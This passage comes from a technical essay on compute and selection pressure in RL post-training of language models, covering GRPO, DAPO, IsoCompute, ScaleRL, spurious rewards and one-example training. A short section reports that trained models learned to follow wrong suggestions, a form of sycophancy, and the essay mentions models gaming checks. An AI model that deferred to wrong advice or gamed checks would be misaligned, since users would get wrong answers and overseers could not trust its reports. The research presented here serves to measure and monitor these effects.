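Two rounds thus achieve with 32 samples what would otherwise take 256. Even with the updates included, they take about a seventh of the operations. Movement grows with the logarithm of compute without training, but roughly in proportion to compute with repeated training. The reward model's errors compound in the same way. Three rounds reach 7.3 nats, which would be past the peak in the made-up example above.

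In practice, fine-tuning only approximates the best-of-n distribution, because the model is trained on a limited sample of winners and has to generalise to other prompts. *BOND* (2024) describes a method that uses more of the information in the samples. It combines ordinary fine-tuning on the winners with a reinforcement-learning term that rewards each answer according to its estimated percentile among the starting model's answers.

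Another approach trains the model to do well when best-of-n sampling is used at inference. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that this requires n new samples for every gradient update, and suggests distillation as an approximation that uses less compute.

Fine-tuning also transfers traits the scorer never rewarded. If winning answers tend to be longer, the model learns to write longer answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this hitchhiking in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and measure it in GRPO, where the covariance formula also applies. After an update, an answer's weight w is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

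A small Qwen model was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt also included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were right varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. Every run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight answers per question.

| Suggestions correct in training | Effect on the trained model |
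|---|---|
| 50%, 75% or 90% | Followed almost every wrong suggestion in the final test |
| 10% or 25%, or no suggestions | Changing the suggestion had almost no effect |

Every condition used the same training questions and the same number of rollouts, so the rollout count can't be used to tell which models learned to follow bad advice. In each condition, the covariances summed over the run came within 0.033 of the measured change. Because the Price equation is an identity, that agreement mainly confirms that sampled answers are enough to estimate the covariance. Soubki and colleagues present the method as a way to monitor a run and don't claim it can forecast one.

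The transmission term is zero for traits such as a text's length or answer, which are the same whichever version of the model wrote the text. The term matters for traits inside the model, because an update can change the activations that the same text produces. To rule this out in a test on internal features, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers after the one they were measuring. The covariance then predicted the change in each feature at each step with a correlation of 0.98. They acknowledge that freezing the other layers may be impractical in realistic training runs, where the measured feature could change its meaning during training.

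## Equal budgets spent differently: the IsoCompute and ScaleRL experiments

GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group of rollouts, so the same number of rollouts can produce a large reward-driven update or none. In a degenerate group, where all the rollouts score the same, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the weights.

Other parts of the objective can still change the weights. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 190 problems that a small mathematics model solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. On these problems the advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the update. PPO doesn't have quite the same problem, because its baseline comes from a value model. If the value model predicts a reward of 0.9 and the answer scores 1, the answer has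 a small positive advantage, whatever the other rollouts scored.

### How often a group is degenerate

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p and samples a group of G independent answers. The answers are all correct with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so the group is degenerate with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
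|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 75% or 25% | 10% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 90% or 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 95% or 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

A batch of 8,000 rollouts in groups of eight therefore has about 992 useful groups if every pass rate is 50%, 337 if it is 95%, and 77 if it is 99%. Sampling takes the same compute in all three cases if the answers are equally long.

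Mixed groups also differ in how hard they push. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, a group with k right answers contributes exactly:

update = √(k(G − k)) ÷ G × (average gradient of right answers − average gradient of wrong answers)

An answer's gradient here is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.33 when one of eight answers is right and 0.50 when four are. The single right answer has a larger advantage, +2.65 compared with +1 for each of the four, but the four add up to +4. Averaged over many groups of eight, including degenerate ones, the factor is about four times as large at a pass rate of 50% as at 5% or 95%.

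The identity holds for the first update on fresh rollouts, without clipping or a KL penalty. It describes the gradient, not the final change in the weights. AdamW, a widely used rule for turning gradients into weight changes, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so it partly offsets a lasting drop in gradient size. The update would still be noisier because it would use fewer groups.

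Real problem sets contain many problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be degenerate, and drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. Groups of 64 would reduce the share only to 17%, partly because the model had solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never. These calculations assume a fixed model, so they don't show how the share changes during training.

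The share of degenerate groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward, tends to grow as the policy improves. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that the share of prompts with mixed groups fell sharply after a certain point in the GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, probably because the model had learned many of the problems. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 problems, each with its own adjustable pass rate, the degenerate share closely followed the formula and rose towards 100% over 150 steps. On hard problems, the share can fall at first because a rising pass rate makes mixed groups more common.

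A GRPO update driven by reward requires a mixed group, but a mixed group doesn't guarantee that the model learns the problem. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used groups of eight and counted the steps on which each prompt contributed an update. Easy prompts averaged 5.26 such steps per run, learnable ones 3.13 and hard ones 2.14. A complete lack of updates therefore can't explain why the hard prompts failed to improve, though the few right answers may have been poor examples to learn from.

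### Filtering and resampling

The simplest way to handle degenerate groups is to drop them after scoring, which saves the compute for updating on them but not for sampling them. For the basic GRPO recipe with a rule check, this takes 2N/m + 6N operations per useful token, where m is the share of sampled tokens in mixed groups. Updating on every group takes 8N/m.

| Share of tokens in mixed groups | Update on everything | Drop degenerate groups first |
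|---|---|---|
| 99% (pass rate 50%, groups of eight) | 8.1N | 8.0N |
| 56% (Big-Math, groups of eight) | 14.3N | 9.6N |
| 34% (pass rate 95%, groups of eight) | 23.8N | 11.9N |
| 8% (pass rate 99%, groups of eight) | 103N | 32N |

In the last row, two developers could learn from the same mixed groups but report compute totals that differ by a factor of three. The larger total would include more arithmetic on zeros but no additional selection.

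Dropping groups shrinks the batch, so *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, introduced dynamic sampling to keep it full. The policy generates 16 answers to each prompt, and the system discards every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong. It keeps sampling new prompts until the remaining groups fill a batch, and then the trainer updates the weights. Every update therefore uses the same number of groups with both right and wrong answers, but the sampling compute per update varies.

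DAPO added its techniques one at a time to the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Dynamic sampling came last and raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any single technique. DAPO reports that dynamic sampling had little effect on overall training time, because a few very long answers already determined how long each round of generation took and the model needed fewer steps to reach the same score. Each step still took more sampling operations, so the total for the run could have risen or fallen, depending on how many steps were saved. The eight-point gain may also depend on the techniques already in place, since the order of additions was fixed.

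*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favourable result for dynamic sampling. With groups of eight, it improved the training objective and used more compute, but did not improve accuracy on the task. The paper's explanation is doubtful because it assumes that the method can remove the right answers to a prompt and leave the wrong ones to be compared, whereas DAPO discards whole groups. The accuracy result could still be correct for that model and data.

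*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a stronger objection, that dynamic sampling with a fixed group size discards most of the hard problems. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 16 contains no correct answer 85% of the time, so DAPO would usually discard the problem and train on one of middling difficulty instead. Reinforce-Ada varies the number of samples by prompt, giving hard problems more chances to produce a correct answer. With the same sampling budget, the two methods can therefore train the model on different problems.

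### IsoCompute: larger groups or more updates

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many rollouts to generate per problem, how many problems to put in a batch and how many updates to make. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this choice in about 120,000 hours of experiments on Nvidia H200 processors. They measured the budget C in rollouts:

C = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × update steps

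With 32 problems per batch, for example, 409,600 rollouts are enough for 1,600 updates at eight rollouts per problem, or 100 updates at 128 rollouts per problem.

On the project's web page, Cheng and colleagues say they count only rollouts because sampling usually takes most of the compute and training compute grows in proportion to it. The first claim holds more often for GPU time than for operations. But they trained once on every rollout, so the ratio of training to sampling operations is the same in every run, and counting both should hardly change the ranking of allocations. They also repeated the analysis with generated tokens as the budget and found nearly the same trend. Runs with equal budgets may still differ in GPU-hours, because large groups let a processor generate more answers in parallel.

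The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with checks on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Cheng and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how often the 7B model solved them in 16 tries. The easy set had 6,000 problems with pass rates of 30–60%, and the hard set had 5,000 with at most one success in 16 tries. They tried groups of 8 to 2,048 rollouts and batches of 32 to 1,024 problems, within limits on the total batch. They measured performance as the average pass rate on 300 held-out problems of the same difficulty.

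The best group size grew with the budget and then levelled off. Small groups improved the model quickly but plateaued early, while larger groups started more slowly and kept improving for longer. On the easy set with 32 problems per batch, the best size levelled off at about 512, and even groups of 2,048 did no better. Cheng and colleagues expected a limit because additional samples can't make up for a fixed set of training problems. When they cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the limit fell to 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting.

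Degenerate groups can't explain the benefit on the easy set, at least early in training, because at a pass rate of 30% a group of eight is degenerate only 6% of the time. They matter much more on hard problems. At a true pass rate of one in 16, a group of eight is degenerate 60% of the time and a group of 64 less than 2%. Even so, the best group size levelled off earlier on the hard set, and groups of 512 gave a worse final result there. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to problems the model almost never solves. Large groups use much of the budget on these problems, whereas smaller groups leave enough for many more updates on problems where the model can make progress.

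The gains also came from different changes in the model. Cheng and colleagues measured how often at least one of four answers was right, which reflects how many problems the model can solve at all. They also measured how often all four were right, which reflects how reliably it solves them.

| Problem set | Best group size for at least one right answer in four | Best group size for four right answers in four |
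|---|---|---|
| Easy | Smaller | Larger |
| Hard | Larger | Smaller |

Large groups therefore mainly make the model more reliable at what it can already do on easy problems, while on hard problems they help it find rare right answers, which training can then make more common. On an even harder set of problems, which the starting model had failed in all 128 tries, the model found more solutions with groups of 256 than with groups of 64, but could end up less reliable.

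For a single problem, theory favours more updates over larger groups of rollouts. Cheng and colleagues argue that practice differs because of interference, where an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. They compared groups of eight and 128 at the same compute. The model initially solved every problem in the easy set at least 30% of the time. Training with groups of eight pushed many of these problems towards a pass rate of 100%, but others ended near zero. Groups of 128 spread the improvement more evenly.

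Changing the number of problems per batch affected the held-out pass rate less than changing the group size did. On the easy set, the effects were 1.9% and 9.2%, respectively. On the hard set, they were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%, and the best allocation was harder to predict.

### ScaleRL: the ceiling and the speed

Khatri and colleagues varied the training recipe itself, in more than 400,000 hours of experiments on Nvidia GB200 processors. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using 48 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts per prompt. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems. They then fitted a curve that rises and levels off as compute C grows:

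pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Because C is in GPU-hours, it includes generation, updates and idle time. In the usual setup of 80 GPUs, 64 GPUs generated rollouts and 16 updated the weights, so generation took 80% of the reserved GPU-hours.

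The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, would have predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the pass rate was levelling off near 65%. Judging by three repeated runs, the error in the estimated maximum pass rate is about 2 percentage points.

| Setting | Fitted ceiling | C_mid | Share of eventual gain at 4,000 GPU-hours | At 16,000 |
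|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL recipe | 0.610 | 2,542 | 70% | 97% |
| Batch of 2,048 rollouts instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 15% | 66% |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 12% | 66% |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 48% | 90% |

The last two columns follow from the fitted values. A developer who stopped after 4,000 GPU-hours could easily reject the larger batch or the longer answers, although both lead to a higher ceiling.

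Two changes to the algorithm also raised the ceiling when Khatri and colleagues added them to a basic recipe. Calculating the model's output layer in 32-bit precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because the generator and trainer then agreed more closely on each token's probability. The other change was to use the CISPO loss function, which limits a favoured token's weight but keeps the token in the update. The ordinary GRPO loss drops such a token once its probability has risen too far, so CISPO can get more training signal from the same rollouts.

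Most other choices, such as how the trainer averages the loss over tokens and how it normalises advantages, mainly changed training speed. Sending new weights to the generators as soon as they were ready, without waiting for a whole round of rollouts to finish, reduced idle time and mainly made training faster. It raised the ceiling only slightly in the main comparison.

However, whether a choice affects the ceiling or the speed can depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Every ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin, even without the new loss or the higher precision, so a choice that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe can make little difference to that of a strong one.

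Dropping degenerate groups followed this pattern. In the first comparison, Khatri and colleagues averaged the loss over either all groups or only the mixed ones. They did not replace the dropped groups, so the amount of sampling was the same. Averaging over mixed groups gave a higher ceiling, likely in part because zeros no longer diluted the average, so the size of the update depended less on how many groups were degenerate. But putting the groups back into the final recipe changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error. The evidence that filtering helps is therefore stronger for the basic recipe than for the final one. Cheng and colleagues left the filter out of their recipe after finding that it reduced instability on hard problems but performed worse than removing the KL and entropy terms.

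Khatri and colleagues also avoided sampling some degenerate groups. Once the policy had solved a prompt at least 90% of the time, they removed the prompt from later passes through the data. Removing these prompts raised the ceiling in the first comparison, though they later listed the choice of training data among the factors that affect speed.

ScaleRL's test of DAPO's recipe gives rare evidence of how much filtering discards in a real run. Refilling the batch would have left some generators waiting for others, so the test started with 1,280 rollouts and dropped the degenerate groups. More than 768 rollouts remained, so at least 60% reached the trainer. If dropped and kept answers were about equally long, sampling took at most 36% of the operations, even with filtering.

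The two studies' results on group size are probably compatible, though they seem to disagree. Khatri and colleagues held the total batch fixed and found little difference between groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32. Cheng and colleagues found large differences, but they tested a much wider range, and in many of their comparisons the total batch grew with the group. Khatri and colleagues also expected that clearer differences might appear with larger batches.

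### What unused rollouts contribute

Rollouts outside mixed groups also matter, because a developer can't know in advance which groups will be mixed. At a pass rate of 5%, the policy needs 20 attempts on average to produce one right answer, and the compute used to find it includes the 19 failures. The policy also can't learn from a right answer it never samples. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight contains a right answer in 8% of cases, a group of 64 in 47% and a group of 512 in more than 99%. Sampling compute therefore limits how much selection is possible, even if it doesn't determine how much takes place.

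Rollouts left out of the update can also guide later choices. *Act Only When It Pays* reports that prompts that are uninformative in one pass through the data tend to stay uninformative for the next few, so a degenerate group helps predict which prompts to skip. ScaleRL also uses past results to remove easy prompts. Xu, Savani and colleagues, in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, generate many rollouts and train only on a chosen subset, which preserved the quality of learning while using far fewer resources for updates. The rejected rollouts did not directly affect the weights, but the system needed them to select the subset.

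The other proposed benefit is a better baseline, since more rollouts give a more precise group average. Cheng and colleagues tested this separately with 128 problems per batch:

| Rollouts used for the baseline | Rollouts used in the update | Operations per problem, relative to the first row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 1 | Lower |
| 256 | 64, chosen at random | 1.75 | About the same as the first row |
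| 256 | 256 | 4 | Best |

The operation counts again assume one pass and no reference model. Using 192 additional rollouts only for the baseline raised the compute by three quarters with almost no benefit. This is good evidence against the baseline argument when groups are already large, but weaker evidence when they are small. At a pass rate of 50%, the average of 64 rewards is typically off by 0.06, compared with 0.18 for eight, so a better baseline could help a group of eight much more.

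The argument from search is weaker if developers can predict which prompts will be informative without sampling answers to them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that estimates a prompt's difficulty before generating any answers, and *ThinkPrior* (2026) aims to do so even at the start of training. *Act Only When It Pays* reports that skipping prompts in advance can avoid a substantial part of the sampling overhead. To the extent that such predictions work, the rollouts they avoid are not needed for selection, and a run that includes those rollouts has a larger compute total for the same pressure.

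Degenerate groups contribute nothing to GRPO's reward term, but other algorithms can learn from them, although the gains so far look small. RL-ZVP gives their tokens advantages based on the policy's uncertainty when generating them. In a comparison in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), adding RL-ZVP to GRPO raised average scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) describes another rule, which did 3.2% better than RL-ZVP when both trained on degenerate groups alone.

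### Task performance and selection pressure

IsoCompute and ScaleRL mainly measure how often a model solves held-out problems similar to those in training. Both also report AIME scores, and ScaleRL includes some programming. In terms of the covariance formula, they track one trait, correctness. They also track entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are, and answer length, mostly to detect unstable training. They don't test whether correct answers tended to come with other habits, such as following bad suggestions or gaming a check, so they can't show how strongly training selected for those habits.

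Held-out performance also does not always reflect the pressure that training applied. DAPO's developers found that final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy. In Cheng and colleagues' runs with only 500 problems, held-out performance fell while training reward kept rising. The updates were still making rewarded answers more likely, but they no longer helped on new problems.

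Two training methods can perform similarly even when they distribute updates differently across problems. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation puts 25% of the update on Big-Math problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 14% without the division. Khatri and colleagues found similar performance with and without it, though their groups of 16 would have made the difference in how updates are distributed smaller.

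ScaleRL's ceiling is likewise a limit on the measured pass rate, not on how far training can move the model. A curve may flatten because most groups have become degenerate, or because strong updates no longer carry over to the held-out problems. Recording the mixed groups at each step and the KL divergence from the starting policy would help distinguish the two explanations. Bay and Yearick suggest testing their formula next in a full language-model run that logs degenerate groups and the size of updates by difficulty.

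## Training with random rewards or a single problem

Replacing the answer checker in a reinforcement-learning run with random rewards hardly changes the compute. The policy still generates rollouts, and the trainer still calculates gradients and updates the weights, but a right answer is no more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way and found that some became much better at mathematics.

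They used GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics, and changed only the rule that assigned rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a test of 500 competition-style problems. The gains after 300 steps were:

| What earned a reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
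| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the coin-toss experiment with settings from Shao and colleagues. Each batch had 128 problems with 16 rollouts each, so 300 steps would take about 614,000 rollouts. With coin-toss rewards, only about one group in 33,000 is degenerate, meaning all 16 rewards match. The updates are therefore close to full strength, but they favour a random set of answers that is, on average, no more correct than the rest.

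Shao and colleagues also tried giving each rollout only a 0.1% chance of a reward. About 98% of groups of 16 would then be degenerate, yet the score eventually rose by a similar amount. When the chance was zero, the score did not change.

Llama and OLMo 2 models, by contrast, mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained with coin-toss rewards or rewards for wrong answers. OLMo 2 improved substantially only with informative rewards.

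### Why noise could help

Shao and colleagues attributed much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code to work through a problem but can't run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised that 65% share to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy within each type of answer had stayed the same, this increase alone would have added about 10 percentage points, roughly half the gain.

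Changing the prompt had a similar effect without training. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. The same opening cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Using Python helps only a model that is good at it, which may explain part of the difference between model families.

Random rewards don't favour code over prose, so something else must have caused the shift towards code. Shao and colleagues suggest clipping, which limits how far one batch can raise or lower a token's probability. With the usual ceiling of 1.2 times the old probability, a token that starts above 83% cannot reach the ceiling, because no probability exceeds 100%. It can still fall below the floor, where updates that would lower it further stop counting but updates that would raise it still count. On average, random rewards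 therefore raise the probability of tokens that were already very likely, which reinforces whatever the model already tends to do.

To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, two of which limited training to one update per batch of rollouts. None gave a reliable improvement over 650 steps, whereas the clipped run gained about 21 points. But unclipped runs varied widely with the random seed, and some improved by chance.

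Chen and colleagues dispute the explanation. In their runs on the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and training often improved the score with clipping switched off. They also calculate that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weak evidence, because under random rewards the ordinary update has no preferred direction, while the correction may have one. Averaging over 300 rollouts would shrink the randomly directed part about 17-fold, and each batch had 2,048 rollouts. The runs that improved without clipping are a stronger objection.

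Chen and colleagues instead propose that strong models suffer less from random rewards, because when most of a group's answers are right, there are few wrong ones to reward by mistake. They report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, already trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 unclipped steps, before its gradients exploded. The argument explains why strong models train more steadily but not why they improve, because by Chen and colleagues' own formulas the expected push towards right answers is zero at every pass rate.

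### Leaked test problems and the 2026 follow-ups

Qwen's training data may also have included MATH-500. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. It completed none of the problems word for word on a newer benchmark.

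Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards raised Qwen's score steadily, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards mainly help the model retrieve memorised answers. Shao and colleagues observed that Qwen stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems were changed, which counts against memorisation as the full explanation.

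Part of the measured gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much better without the official chat template, and that much of the apparent gain only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the level it reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outscore the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

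In 2026, the debate moved towards what a model must have learned beforehand. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* describes layers that appear to switch a model from reasoning to memorised answers, but it treats any question that changes from wrong to right during training as leaked, so it partly assumes what it sets out to explain. In their revised abstract from February, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping and warn that such gains may not reflect real improvements in capability.

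Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training on newly generated arithmetic problems. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of them. Training with correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and training with random rewards added 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens of midtraining, the starting score was 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Because the problems were new, leaked test problems can't easily explain this larger gain.

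Mao and colleagues also trained both versions on identical stored rollouts with identical random rewards. On the earlier version's rollouts, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On the later version's rollouts, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Each comparison also used the same number of update steps, so the difference in gains came from the model being trained.

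However, these gains are unreliable. Across twelve versions from midtraining, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Drift alone can also raise the average, since a model that starts at 13.5% has far more room to go up than down. Mao and colleagues report best runs as high as 80.0%, but picking the best of 16 runs by test score is a form of best-of-n selection, which uses the information about right answers that the random rewards left out.

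*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, treats the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. For compute accounting, the cause matters less than the result. The rewards did not systematically favour correct answers, so a count of hundreds of thousands of rollouts is not enough to show that training favoured them.

### One problem and about two million rollouts

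Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, kept a meaningful reward but trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included that one. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with 1,209.

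Each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight rollouts per copy, or 1,024 rollouts, the same number as with the larger set. Training on one geometry problem reached its best MATH-500 score, 74.4%, after 1,940 steps, or about two million rollouts. Training on the 1,209 problems reached its best score, 75.2%, after 1,160 steps, or about 1.2 million rollouts. Much of the gain can come far sooner. Training on a different single problem brought the model to 64.0% by step 20, after about 20,000 rollouts.

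In the most closely studied run, the training problem was about wind pressure on a sail. The model could already do nearly all of it, and its answers varied only because of the last step, a cube root. The supplied answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong (the true value is about 12.7). By step 100, the model almost always gave the supplied answer, but its test scores kept rising. Much later, its reasoning on the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct working, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

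Wang and colleagues removed parts of the training objective and changed the supplied answer to find out what caused the gain. The entropy bonus in the table encourages varied output and doesn't depend on rewards.

| Training on the wind problem | Best MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Full objective, answer 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Reward term alone | 71.8% |
| Entropy bonus alone | 63.4% |
| KL penalty and weight decay, no reward or entropy bonus | 39.0% |
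| Full objective, answer 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Full objective, wrong answer 4 | 57.0% |
| Full objective, answer 929725, which the model never guessed | 64.4% |

The entropy bonus alone gave 27.4 points, about 70% of the full gain, even though it does not favour correct answers. The reward still mattered. When the model was rewarded for the plausible but wrong answer 4, it learned to give that answer, and its test score ended about seven points below that of the run with the unguessable answer, which received almost no rewards.

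One wind problem can't teach number theory or probability, but scores rose in every topic on the test, so training must mostly have made existing abilities easier to use. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain to fixing the format of the model's answers, and they find the same for the gain from the full training set. The effect was much smaller in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, where training on one problem raised the six-test average from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on 1,209 problems raised it to 19.8%.

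*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. These results do not show that reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities. For the OLMo 2 model at the end of pretraining, replacing random rewards with correct ones raised the average gain from 4.3 points to 79.5.

### At most one bit per rollout

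A pass-or-fail reward can carry at most one bit of information, and carries less when the result is predictable. If the policy passes with probability p, the average is:

bits per rollout = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per million tokens, 100-token rollouts | Bits per million tokens, 10,000-token rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 10,000 | 100 |
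| 25% or 75% | 0.81 | 8,100 | 81 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 4,700 | 47 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 810 | 8 |

At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits of information, but the policy needs 100 attempts on average to get one. A 10,000-token rollout takes at least 100 times as many operations as a 100-token one, but its reward carries no more information.

The formula gives an upper limit on how much information the reward carries about correctness. A fair coin toss also has one bit of entropy, but Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. At a pass rate of 50%, a checker that mislabels 20% of answers provides about 0.28 bits of information about correctness.

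Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) used this limit to predict how small a change to the weights reinforcement learning needs. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called rank. In one experiment, the lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. Rank 1, the smallest setting, adds about 3 million weights, which should be ample to store that information. In the lab's tests, rank 1 did as well as training all 8 billion original weights.

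The limit is valid because, once the starting weights, the problems and the random seeds are fixed, only the rewards can make one run end differently from another. But even if so few parameters can store the information, training may not find a good solution in them, so the experiment is needed as well as the argument.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 5.3 million rollouts, so by the same reasoning its rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits. For pretraining, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates from GPT-4's size that a model can store about 3 bits per training token, which would be about 4.4 × 10¹³ bits for DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have supplied about a ten-millionth as much information as pretraining, though it used 0.2–0.6% as many operations. The 3-bit figure is a rough guess about storage, but the gap would still be huge even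 if that figure were far off.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) asks why reinforcement learning works on language models. One answer is that a large change in behaviour may need very little information. Raising the frequency of a behaviour from 0.1% to 90% on a given prompt takes a KL divergence of at least 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. Once pretraining has supplied facts, grammar and skills, rewards only need to select among behaviours the model can already produce.

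The one-bit limit also depends on the type of reward. A full ranking of eight rollouts carries up to 15.3 bits, or 1.9 per rollout. A scorer that marks each of 100 reasoning steps right or wrong can supply up to 100 bits, though fewer if an early mistake makes later marks predictable. A written critique can carry even more, but only if the training method uses its text. If the trainer receives only a pass or fail, the limit is still one bit, however much compute the judge used to write the critique.

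Fine-tuning on the successful rollouts is subject to the same limit. The trainer computes a loss on every token, but the policy generated those tokens, so the only new information is which rollouts passed.

Mao and colleagues raise a deeper objection to counting bits. A mathematics problem already determines its answer, so in Shannon's sense no information is missing. The model may still lack the ability to work the answer out, and training can improve that ability without providing any new information about the answer. The number of bits in the rewards limits what the model can learn from them, but it doesn't measure everything that changes during training.

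### Movement and selection

Training with random rewards changes a policy without selecting for correctness, but training can also select very strongly for correctness while changing the policy only a little. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. At similar scores on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tests, while the supervised fine-tuned models lost much more.

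Forgetting depended mainly on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. This distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. There, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate the fully correct set of labels closest to the starting model. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the distance seems to matter more than the algorithm.

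Reinforcement learning tends to stay close because it trains on the policy's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding all wrong answers, and keeping the right ones in their original proportions, gives the closest policy that is always right. Under idealised conditions, training with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the closest such policy it can represent. If the starting pass rate is p, the minimum distance is ln(1/p) nats. An invented example has a policy that is right a quarter of the time, in either of two writing styles:

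| Policy | Right, style A | Right, style B | Wrong | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
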